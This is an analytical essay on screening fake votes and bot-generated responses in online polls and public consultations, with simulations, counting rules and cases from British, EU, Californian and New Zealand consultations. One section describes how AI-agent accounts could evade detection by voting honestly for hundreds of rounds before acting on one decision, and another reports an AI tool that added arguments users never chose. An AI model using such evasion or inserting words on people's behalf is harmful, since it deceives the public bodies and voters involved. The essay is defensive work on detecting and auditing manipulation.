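A lottery that excludes 30% of all participants has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 70%, so it leaves the ratio of authentic to inauthentic participants unchanged. Some classifiers do worse. In the simulation's mixed population at high noise, the mixture model excluded 50% of authentic voters and missed 54% of the lone wolves who upvote on cue. Because these two rates add up to more than 100%, screening increased the ratio of these lone wolves to authentic voters.

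A better mix may still not be good enough, because the false negative rate has to be below (*A*/*M*)(1 − *a*)(2*p* − 1). This limit shrinks towards zero as competence approaches one half. The table gives the limit for equal numbers of authentic voters and coordinated accounts.

| Competence | Limit on *b* if no authentic voter is excluded | Limit on *b* if 20% are excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 48% |
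| 0.65 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.51 | 2% | 1.6% |

The same classifier error rate can do more harm when the question is harder. Suppose that 100 authentic voters face 100 coordinated accounts backing the wrong answer, and that screening misses 13% of those accounts, as both methods did with boosters. At a competence of 0.8, the correct answer gets 80 votes to 33 on average and will almost certainly win. At 0.55, it gets 55 votes to 58 on average and wins only about 38% of the time, compared with 82% if screening had caught every coordinated account.

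### Majority correctness after screening in the simulation

Jahn and colleagues measured the effect of screening on three hypothetical groups for each method, population and noise level. The average group has the mix of voter types that the average error rates imply. The best-case group assumes error rates two standard deviations below average, and the worst-case group assumes two standard deviations above.

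When only one inauthentic type was present, screening with the mixture model made the majority correct 100% of the time, for all three types and at every noise level. K-means did the same for boosters and lone wolves. With lone wolves, however, screening made much difference only at low noise. At medium and high noise, the majority was almost always correct without screening, so k-means did no harm by admitting 97% of lone wolves at high noise.

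K-means performed worse with distorters at high noise and with the mixed population. The table compares its results with those of the unscreened votes, first over all rounds and then over the rounds in which the boosters' and distorters' cues were both present.

| Population | Rounds | No screening | K-means, best case | K-means, average case | K-means, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorters, high noise | all | 97.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.6% |
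| Distorters, high noise | cues present | 77.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| Mixed, low noise | all | 66.2% | 100% | 82.2% | 64.2% |
| Mixed, low noise | cues present | 74.8% | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

In the worst case involving distorters, k-means keeps all 100 of them and excludes 19 of the 100 authentic voters. This leaves the result no worse than it would be without screening, but only because the distorters already won whenever they promoted a bad post.

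In the worst case for the mixed population, k-means excludes every authentic voter and leaves the decision to inauthentic ones. The majority is then correct less often than it would be without screening. This happened in about one run in five.

The average case doesn't show this because it describes a group with 80 authentic voters, which k-means almost never selected. The 82.2% is the score of a group with average membership, not the average score of the groups k-means selected, so an organiser shouldn't expect that result from screening a poll.

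Even that improvement came only from the easier rounds, those without both cues. At low noise, about two thirds of rounds have both cues. Majority correctness in those rounds stayed at 74.8%, the share of good posts, because the remaining voters still upvoted everything. In the other rounds, it must have risen from about 48% to 97% to produce the overall figures.

The mixture model did better in the mixed population. At low noise, its average error rates leave 96 authentic voters and 27 inauthentic ones. The authentic voters' expected lead is about 58 votes, so the 27 could not overturn it even if they all voted wrongly. Jahn and colleagues report that the mixture model beat the unscreened vote in the average and best cases at every noise level. In the worst case at high noise, neither method beat it. The mixture model's error rates vary so much there that adding two standard deviations to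 them removes every authentic voter.

### Why missed accounts usually do more damage

Jahn and colleagues favour precaution because admitting a coordinated account does more damage than excluding an authentic voter. Excluding one authentic voter reduces the correct answer's expected lead by 0.6 votes at a competence of 0.8, and by 0.1 votes at 0.55. Admitting one coordinated account reduces it by one vote in both cases.

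When voters are highly competent, wrongly excluding a person and wrongly admitting a coordinated account differ only modestly in their effect per voter. But coordinated accounts can reverse the correct option's lead, while excluding authentic voters at random only shrinks it, because those who remain are still more likely to be right than wrong.

These effects are connected, however. The next table shows how often the majority is right at a competence of 0.8 when all the remaining false votes go to the wrong answer.

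| Authentic voters left | No false votes left | 13 false votes left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 50 | almost 100% | over 99% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 62% |

Excluding three quarters of the authentic voters has almost no effect on the result if screening has also caught every false account. If screening has missed 13 false accounts, the same exclusions make a near-certain result only about 50% likely. An organiser who lowers the threshold to catch more false accounts therefore has to be sure that the lower threshold catches them.

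On harder questions, wrongly screening out authentic voters makes the group less accurate even without an attack. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, 100 authentic voters reach a correct majority about 82% of the time, but 25 do so about 69% of the time.

*Whom to Ask?* (2012), an earlier study of jury selection on microblogs, looked for the most reliable jury among 1,000 simulated candidates with different error rates. The best jury had to be small only when the candidates' average error rate exceeded about one half. When most candidates were reliable, the best size varied at random, presumably because many sizes worked almost equally well. This supports the view that a competent group can lose some members without becoming much less reliable, but it doesn't show that removing them is useful in itself.

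### Saving the block for one vote

The classifiers made most of their errors at high noise, where the inauthentic voters did the least damage on average. This is because an account that acts on its cue less often leaves fewer suspicious votes in its record and also spoils fewer decisions.

Jahn and colleagues see this as a trade-off that platforms could exploit. Screening forces operators to use more of their accounts' votes to hide, so each successful manipulation takes more votes. A platform could raise that number further by ignoring an account's votes until it has cast a minimum number, which would also give the classifier early data.

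The trade-off protects the average decision, but an operator may care about only one decision. The rounds in which the cue is present give a first test of whether screening protects individual decisions. In these rounds, even at high noise, the mixture model raises majority correctness from 77% to 100% when boosters or distorters are the only inauthentic type. In the worst case, k-means brings no improvement against distorters. A block that acts in 10% of rounds leaves about 50 manipulated votes in a record of 500, which is often enough to expose it.

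A patient operator would leave far less evidence. If the boosters vote honestly in 499 rounds and use their cue only in the last, the expected correlation between two of them, by the formulas used earlier, is 0.297, the same to three decimal places as between two authentic voters. The last vote doesn't identify them either, because authentic voters who made a mistake chose the same answer.

If the classifier cannot tell the boosters from authentic voters, *a* + *b* is about 1 and screening does not raise the share of authentic voters. If it labels the whole group authentic, all 100 boosters remain and the 100 authentic voters cannot outvote them. Yet average majority correctness over the 500 rounds falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an organiser who monitors that average would not notice the problem.

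The trade-off therefore works best against operators who need repeated influence, such as those who promote every post from one source. It offers little protection to a one-time grant vote or referendum. The operator must cast 499 honest votes per account, but an AI agent can do this with little effort, and an operator with enough accounts could use a new block of accounts for each important decision. A large number of authentic voters still protects the result, as does a check that makes accounts expensive to obtain.

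### Small groups

A committee or discussion group has few votes to offset mistakes. Suppose five people, each with a 0.8 probability of choosing the right answer, vote with two AI agents that both choose the wrong one.

| Voters who remain | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| Five people, no agents (perfect screening) | 94.2% |
| Three people, no agents | 89.6% |
| Four people, one agent | 81.9% |
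| Five people, two agents (no screening) | 73.7% |
| Three people, two agents | 51.2% |

Screening that removes both agents is worthwhile here even if it also removes two people. If it removes two people and neither agent, the group's decision is no better than a coin toss.

Average error rates are also less informative for a small group. At a false positive rate of 5%, a classifier wrongly excludes at least one member of a group of five people in about 23% of votes. Each exclusion removes a fifth of the group, so a vote has either no error of this kind or a large one.

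### Votes on preferences

The calculations so far assume that the question has a correct answer. A choice between a playground and a car park may not have one, so a natural alternative test is whether the same option wins as would win if every authentic voter, and nobody else, were counted.

The arithmetic is similar for votes on preferences, with the share of authentic voters who support the leading option replacing competence. A close vote is therefore as easy to overturn as a vote on a very hard factual question. If 52% of residents favour a proposal, it leads by 4 votes per 100 residents, so an opposing block only slightly larger than 4% of the number of residents can defeat it.

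False positives, which exclude real people, matter more in small groups. If 100 people split 52 to 48 and the screen wrongly removes ten of them at random, the result becomes a tie about 13% of the time and reverses about 6% of the time. The risk is much smaller in a large electorate, because random exclusions from 10,000 voters will take supporters and opponents nearly in proportion to their numbers.

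### When the screen removes one side more often

A large number of voters does not protect the result if the false positive rate depends on voters' opinions. Suppose 100,000 people vote, with no AI agents among them, and 52% favour a proposal. If the screen wrongly removes 10% of the supporters but only 2% of the opponents, the proposal loses by 47,040 votes to 46,800.

| | Before screening | Wrongly removed | After screening |
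|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 52,000 (52%) | 5,200 | 46,800 (49.9%) |
| Opponents | 48,000 (48%) | 960 | 47,040 (50.1%) |

The proposal loses even though no one tried to manipulate the vote. The overall false positive rate of 6.2% does not show this problem.

If the screen removes 2% of opponents, the share of supporters it has to remove to reverse the result rises quickly with the size of the majority:

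| True support | Supporters the screen must wrongly remove |
|---|---|
| 51% | more than 5.8% |
| 52% | more than 9.5% |
| 55% | more than 19.8% |
| 60% | more than 34.7% |

Error rates this uneven are plausible. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's detector flagged about 30% of the Telegram channels in some categories and almost none in others. A text classifier that flags second-language writers more often could skew a consultation on services for migrants, and a clustering method could remove activists who campaign together for one side.

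Courts face a related problem when they try to exclude biased jurors. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare two procedures in which the opposing parties can veto jurors. In the "Struck" procedure, the parties see all the candidates before using their vetoes, while in "Strike and Replace" they see them one at a time. Struck is better at excluding extreme jurors, while Strike and Replace represents minorities better, but only if the minority and the majority are polarised. Online screening uses different rules, but a filter that removes participants for unusual answers could also reduce the representation of a group whose sincere views are far from the average.

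An organiser can compare the opinions of the people excluded with those of everyone else. In the example above, 84% of the people removed are supporters, which is a clear warning that the screen may be biased against them. But removing a real block of AI agents posing as supporters would produce the same pattern. The comparison can therefore show that the result depends on the screen, but not whether the screen removed real supporters or fake ones.

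### Weighting votes instead of excluding them

It seems arbitrary to exclude someone who is 51% likely to be inauthentic but fully count someone who is 49% likely to be. The organiser could instead weight each vote by the probability that the voter is authentic, so that a participant who is 60% likely to be authentic counts as 0.6 of a vote. If the probabilities are calibrated, the weights add up to the expected number of authentic voters.

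That doesn't guarantee the right balance between the options. Suppose 100 participants each have a 40% probability of being inauthentic. The 60 authentic participants split evenly, and the 40 inauthentic ones all vote yes.

| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic votes only | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| All votes | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Weighted votes | 42 | 18 | 70% |

Weighting reduces the group's influence on a larger vote, but the block keeps its full advantage within the group. The probabilities are correct for the group as a whole but not for either side, because 57% of the yes voters are false and none of the no voters are. Weighting would correct the balance only if the probabilities were also calibrated among the supporters of each option.

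A classifier may be unsure whether 100 similar accounts are all friends or all bots. They should count for either 100 votes or none. Giving them 60 votes is wrong in both cases, but it avoids the worst mistake of counting 100 bots or excluding 100 people.

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many paid workers label data, weight people by accuracy instead. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives each worker a weight proportional to 2*w* − 1 on yes-or-no questions, where *w* is the worker's estimated accuracy. A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.6, and one who guesses gets 0. If no answers are known at the start, the method provisionally treats the majority's answers as correct and uses them to estimate each worker's accuracy. It then recounts the votes with the new weights and repeats the process.

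A coordinated block can gain influence from this procedure. With the simulation's 100 authentic voters and 100 boosters at low noise, the boosters often decide the majority, so they agree with it 95% of the time, while the authentic voters agree with it only 69% of the time. The first reweighting would give each booster a weight of 0.90 and each authentic voter 0.375, so a booster's vote would count more than twice as much as an authentic voter's.

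Weighting voters by their accuracy on posts with known answers would not stop the boosters from getting a bad post approved. Most posts in the simulation are good, so boosters who upvote them are usually right. Their true accuracy is 76%, close to the authentic voters' 80%, so each booster's vote would have a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.6 for an authentic voter's. When the boosters promote a bad post, the wrong answer would still win by about 65 weighted votes to 48. Accuracy weights are designed for voters who make mistakes independently, and the boosters are usually right or wrong together. An organiser who measured accuracy only on bad posts would find that the boosters are right just 20% of the time.

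Weights can also depend on an assumption about how many participants are honest. *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers* (2017) simulated 50 workers who could skip questions, with three tasks and three test questions whose answers were known. Fourteen were spammers, of whom seven answered everything and seven skipped everything. A weighting rule designed to account for spammers performed best, and a simple majority performed worst. A rule designed for honest workers beat the simple majority when there were few spammers, but not when there were many, probably because a rule that gives more weight to people who answer confidently also gives more weight to spammers who answer everything.

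### Counting rules that tolerate false votes

Another approach is to accept that some false votes will remain and limit their effect on the outcome. Researchers call a fake or duplicate identity a Sybil. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, study votes in which one option is to keep things as they are. They want a voting rule to provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that Sybils cannot impose a change that honest voters reject, and liveness means that honest voters can still make a change that Sybils oppose.

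In one example, there are three honest voters and two Sybils. Two of the honest voters prefer the status quo, but the Sybils vote with the third for a change, which wins 3 to 2. Requiring more than 90% of the vote would prevent this, since a change would then need all five votes. But the two Sybils could then block any change, even one that all three honest voters wanted.

Meir and colleagues propose adding virtual votes for the status quo. Suppose everyone takes part and a share σ of them are Sybils. In the worst case, the honest voters are evenly divided and all the Sybils support the change, so there must be as many virtual votes as Sybils. The change then needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of the real and false votes together. If the Sybils instead oppose it, the honest voters need a larger majority among themselves:

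| Sybil share | Share of votes needed for change | Honest support needed if all Sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |

If Sybils made up one third of voters, even unanimous honest voters would only tie. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same one-third limit from work by Shahaf and colleagues.

Abstention makes safety harder to achieve, because the honest voters who stay away may be the ones who oppose the change. If μ is the share of all voters who are honest but do not vote, safety in the worst case requires virtual votes equal to the Sybils and the absent honest voters combined. Honest voters who do take part can then still make a change only if

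3σ + 2μ < 1

With 10% Sybils, at most 35% of voters can be absent. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. No rule could guarantee both properties at that turnout without assuming something about who stays away. The guarantee is easier to achieve if the active voters are a random sample. Meir and colleagues also study letting absent voters delegate their votes to the active voter with the nearest opinion.

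Wrongly excluding a person has the same effect on the count as that person not voting. A group can therefore combine the rule with screening by adding one virtual vote for each Sybil that remains and each person wrongly excluded. The next table applies this to the two invented polls from the beginning, in which 1,000 people and bots take part. The classifier catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people.

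| | Bots left | People excluded | Virtual votes needed | Share of counted votes needed for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% bots, no screening | 100 | 0 | 100 | 55.0% |
| 10% bots, screening | 20 | 45 | 65 | 53.7% |
| 2% bots, no screening | 20 | 0 | 20 | 51.0% |
| 2% bots, screening | 4 | 49 | 53 | 52.8% |

Screening reduces the number of virtual votes only if it removes more bots than people. When bots are rare, this classifier removes about three people for every bot, so an organiser who wants worst-case protection would do better to count everyone and require 51%. The worst case assumes that every excluded person opposed the change. If false positives are unrelated to opinion, the excluded people come from both sides and the organiser needs fewer virtual votes.

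The organiser doesn't have to identify any Sybils to use such a rule, but does need an upper limit on their number. The rule also favours people who prefer the status quo. That may be reasonable for decisions about changing a constitution or spending a common fund, but a platform that ranks posts or a ministry that reports how opinion divides has no status quo to protect.

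## Screening real votes when nobody knows who is authentic

A ministry that reports how opinion divides has to decide which responses to leave out, and it has no list of real respondents to check its decision against. Two cases show how much one can determine from the visible evidence: a study of likes on Danish political Twitter, and a British consultation in which the health department excluded three quarters of the responses.

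### Identical likes on Danish political Twitter

Jahn and Rendsvig grouped 47,714 Twitter users by whether they had liked exactly the same Danish political tweets. About half matched nobody, but 27% fell into 50 groups of at least 50 members. The likes the researchers bought for their own test tweets formed separate groups.

The researchers chose this rule because it is the strictest measure of similarity, so any looser method would also group these users together. But the rule is strict only for active users, because those with few likes can easily match by chance. If people chose at random among 100 equally popular tweets, two people with five likes each would match about once in 75 million pairs. With two likes each, they would match once in 4,950 pairs, and with one like each, as most users in the 50 large groups had, once in 100.

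Jahn and Rendsvig calculate how unlikely large groups are by assuming that each further member has a 95% chance of matching without coordination. The probability is then about 5% for a group of 60, 0.6% for a group of 100, and less than 1 in 10<sup>71</sup> for the largest group, which has 3,217 members. The calculation does not apply to people whose only like is the same popular tweet, because they match automatically.

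Gaps in the data make profiles look even more alike. With the researchers' settings, their script never requested the names of users who liked a tweet with only one or two likes. Someone who liked one popular tweet and one obscure tweet could therefore appear to have liked only the popular one.

The bought likes are also a weaker test than they seem. The method will always group accounts that like a test tweet and nothing else under the hashtag, just as it groups people who like only one popular tweet. The purchase shows that the method can detect bought likes of this kind, but it doesn't show how many of the other large groups consist of sincere people.

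A better test would compare tweets of similar popularity and look for an unusually high share of likers who liked nothing else. The researchers' test tweets would probably stand out, but so would a sincere tweet that spread beyond the hashtag's regular readers. Timing would help only with sellers who delivered their likes almost simultaneously, and others delivered them more slowly. Exempting accounts with a single like would protect most sincere users, but an operator could avoid detection by using each account once.

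The same difficulty is worse in a one-off poll, where everyone who picks the same option has the same voting record. Jahn and Rendsvig recommend using their method as a first step toward checking content and accounts and warn against treating it as a verdict on individual users.

### The British consultation on smoking and vaping

Between 12 October and 6 December 2023, the British government asked the public about banning tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and about measures against youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the Department of Health and Social Care identified 90,835 as fraudulent and analysed the remaining 27,921.

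The department said the data in the flagged responses did not fit the path a person takes through the online form. It also said that many of the responses were duplicates, and that they arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses. Its short explanation included no error rate.

Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore obtained more detail through a freedom of information request and published it in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises their findings. None of the flagged responses contained written comments. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number listed social media as where they had heard about the consultation.

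The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments. Most were optional, so a person who cares only about disposable vapes might well answer just three. But among 90,000 such people, some would surely have answered a fourth question or left a comment. The uniformity of the responses is therefore much stronger evidence than the brevity of any one of them.

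Short responses are not generally a reliable sign of bots. In a health survey described in *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left an average of 5% of questions blank, compared with 13% for probable humans.

Duplication is weak evidence here for the same reason as on Danish Twitter. Three tick-box answers allow few combinations, so real people who agreed would often submit identical responses. The IP addresses and the mismatch with the form are more informative, but they show how the responses were sent, not whether each one came from a real person. A campaign website that submitted answers on its visitors' behalf could send thousands of responses from one address without following the form. Maani and Gilmore cite an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.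 The published accounts of the vaping consultation don't mention a campaign website that submitted responses this way.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department first refused their request for all responses because of the cost, then cited exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the metadata of the flagged responses. It released only the answers. The researchers could not identify the sender, the motive or any commercial sponsor, but they consider the pattern consistent with earlier campaigns by the tobacco industry.

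The Guardian and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, went further than this evidence by attributing the responses to AI. The paper itself does not identify the technology that produced them. A simple script that sends the same form repeatedly would be enough to produce responses with three ticked boxes and no text. The consultation is good evidence that automated responses can overwhelm a public body, but it does not show how well a department could detect AI agents that fill in the whole form.

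### How many exclusions could have been mistakes

The exclusions reversed the result on disposable vapes. Among the responses the department kept, 79.6% of those who answered the question supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and 2.4% did not know. Maani and Gilmore calculate that if every response had counted, 81.3% would have opposed them.

These figures imply that about 26,800 of the people whose responses the department kept answered the question, of whom about 21,300 supported restrictions and 4,800 opposed them. Suppose that *x* of the flagged responses came from real people, all of them opponents. Supporters still outnumber opponents as long as

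21,300 > 4,800 + *x*

so the result changes only if *x* is above about 16,500, or 18% of the flagged responses.

| Flagged responses that were genuine | Support restrictions | Oppose restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 18% |
| 1% (about 900) | 77% | 21% |
| 5% (about 4,500) | 68% | 30% |
| 10% (about 9,100) | 59% | 39% |
| 18% (about 16,500) | 49% | 49% |
| All (90,835) | 18% | 81% |

At the break-even point, the department would have excluded about 77% of real opponents and no supporters. Ordinary classification errors are very unlikely to be this one-sided. A campaign website for opponents could produce this pattern, but only if about 16,500 real people had used it.

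The finding that most respondents supported restrictions is therefore fairly secure, but the exact share is less certain. If even one in twenty flagged responses was genuine, estimated support falls from four in five to about two in three.

The department may also have missed some inauthentic responses. The signs it described would catch a crude script, but not a careful operator who filled in the whole form at an ordinary pace from many addresses. Still, such responses would have to make up about 77% of the counted supporters to have created the majority for restrictions. The department told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case". It knows how many responses it flagged but, as Maani pointed out, not how many false ones it missed.

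### Real people who respond through a campaign's software

The most difficult recent cases involve people who took part through software that someone else provided. In 2026, the European Commission received about 88,000 responses in a month to a consultation on tobacco rules. Similar consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000. Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of the responses and concluded that AI had written 22,500. Most of those came from a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris had promoted to its customers, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), an account of the investigation by the National Committee Against Smoking, a campaign group.

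Users answered a few questions about their habits and concerns, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Only one of the eleven concerns they could choose favoured stricter rules. The journalists also found at least 50 responses in which the tool had added objections to stricter rules that the user never picked. Philip Morris denied steering the responses and called the campaign "a legitimate contribution" (DutchNews, *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, 2026). The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded the company for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising (*Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*).

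The Commission could count each of the 22,500 responses as one person's position, since removing them all would exclude many people who really do oppose the rules and chose to submit the text. But counting every argument in them as the user's own would be wrong. The Commission could disregard how often a particular argument appears, because the tool largely determined that.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, received more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for public campaigns, and some may carry the names of people who never took part. The district's board rejected the proposal 7 to 5 in June 2025, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

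When the district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it or did not know about the message (CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026)). Those replies are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. If three of ten people who replied denied writing, the best estimate would be 6,000 false comments, but if three of 300 did, it would be 200.

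Officials can also make the opposite error and dismiss real people as bots. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received about 23,000 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, of which 20,108 opposed it and 76 fully or partly supported it (*Summary of Submissions for proposed Regulatory Standards Bill*). David Seymour, the minister behind the bill, claimed that "bots" had created 99.5% of the submissions (RNZ, *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'*, 2025).

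In another article, RNZ (2025) reported that Seymour gave no evidence for the claim and that activists had used online tools to help people submit. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) received a formal request for its evidence and its definition of a "bot". Even if 99.5% of the opposing submissions had been fake, about 100 real ones would have remained, still more than the 76 in favour.

The ministry included the opposing submissions in its published count, so they were publicly mislabelled but not wrongly excluded. X's faulty spam filter in March 2026 is a clearer example of wrongful exclusion. Public bodies do not appear to have published error rates for their screening in any of these consultations.

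### What an organiser can record and test

Some checks are possible only if the organiser prepares for them before voting opens. An Irish consultation on tobacco and vaping asked respondents whether they lived in Ireland but collected no identifying information. After a warning that a vaping company had offered people financial incentives to respond, the health department said it could not identify any response as fraudulent. It accepted the answers about residence at face value (The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024)). Four days after its own consultation opened, the British department added IP addresses to the data it collected (change log of the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023)).

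An organiser can measure some errors by planting participants whose status is known. Planted fake accounts show what share of similar fakes the screen catches, and the organiser can remove their votes afterwards. Planted real people are just as important, because they show how often the screen excludes someone by mistake. Jahn and Rendsvig bought fake likes but had no comparable group of known sincere users. They could have asked volunteers to like whichever tweets they wished and counted how many of the volunteers ended up in large groups.

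The number of volunteers limits what this check can show. If the screen flags none of *n* known people, the false positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 100 volunteers, the rate could still be about 3%, and with 300 it could be about 1%. The volunteers should also take part in the ways the screen is most likely to flag by mistake. In the British consultation, they would have included people who answered only three questions and people on both sides of the issue.

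### Auditing a random sample

Planted participants may differ from the people who take part, so the organiser should also contact a random sample of actual respondents. Suppose the British department had been able to trace 200 randomly chosen flagged responses and had found real people behind ten of them. It would then estimate that 5% of flagged responses were genuine, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. The whole interval is well below the 18% needed to change the result. An audit of a few hundred responses can therefore show whether a conclusion about 90,000 is safe, even though it cannot correct each mistake.

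The main difficulty is that many real people do not reply. The organiser can estimate how many by contacting a sample of unflagged respondents in the same way. Suppose 60 of 200 unflagged respondents, who are probably real, confirm their answers, but only 10 of 200 flagged ones do. If real people in both groups are equally likely to reply, about 17% of the flagged responses are genuine. That is close enough to 18% to leave the result in doubt.

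A reply does not prove that a person wrote it, since an AI agent can answer email. A response to a phone call or letter would be harder to fake, though an operator who pays real people would still escape detection. Auditors should also ask people whether the submitted answers match their opinions, because a real respondent to the European consultation might disown an argument that the tool had added.

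The California case shows why the sample has to be random and why the organiser should publish how many people it contacted, how many replied and how many denied writing the comments. A website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets people search for comments under their names. It can uncover individual cases of misuse, but people who suspect a problem are more likely to search, so their reports cannot give the overall rate of misuse.

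A poll of randomly chosen people is a rougher check on the whole count. In the British consultation, 63.2% of counted respondents supported the generational ban on tobacco sales. A YouGov poll for the charity Action on Smoking and Health found that 75% of adults in England supported the government's broader smokefree ambition. The questions differ, and people with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation, so the gap is not evidence of fraud. A poll with the same wording would be more useful, especially if screening changed which side had more support.

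### Publishing both results

The organiser can always publish the result with and without the flagged responses. The British government reported how many responses it had excluded, but its published result for disposable vapes covered only the responses it kept. Almost three years later, the public learned from Maani and Gilmore's request what answers the excluded responses contained.

The organiser should give the two results along with the number of mistaken exclusions that would change the outcome, which is about 16,500 for disposable vapes. If that number is small compared with the likely number of errors, the organiser should audit the flagged responses before announcing a winner.

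It also helps to repeat the count using one sign of inauthenticity at a time. In the British case, one version could exclude only responses incompatible with the form, and another only those from addresses that sent hundreds of responses. If support for restrictions fell sharply when the department stopped using one of these signs, readers would know which evidence to examine.

Publishing the exact screening rules could help an operator evade them next time, and publishing IP addresses can identify people. An organiser can limit both risks by giving an independent auditor confidential access to the full records. The auditor could then publish an estimate of the errors without revealing who took part or exactly how the screen works.
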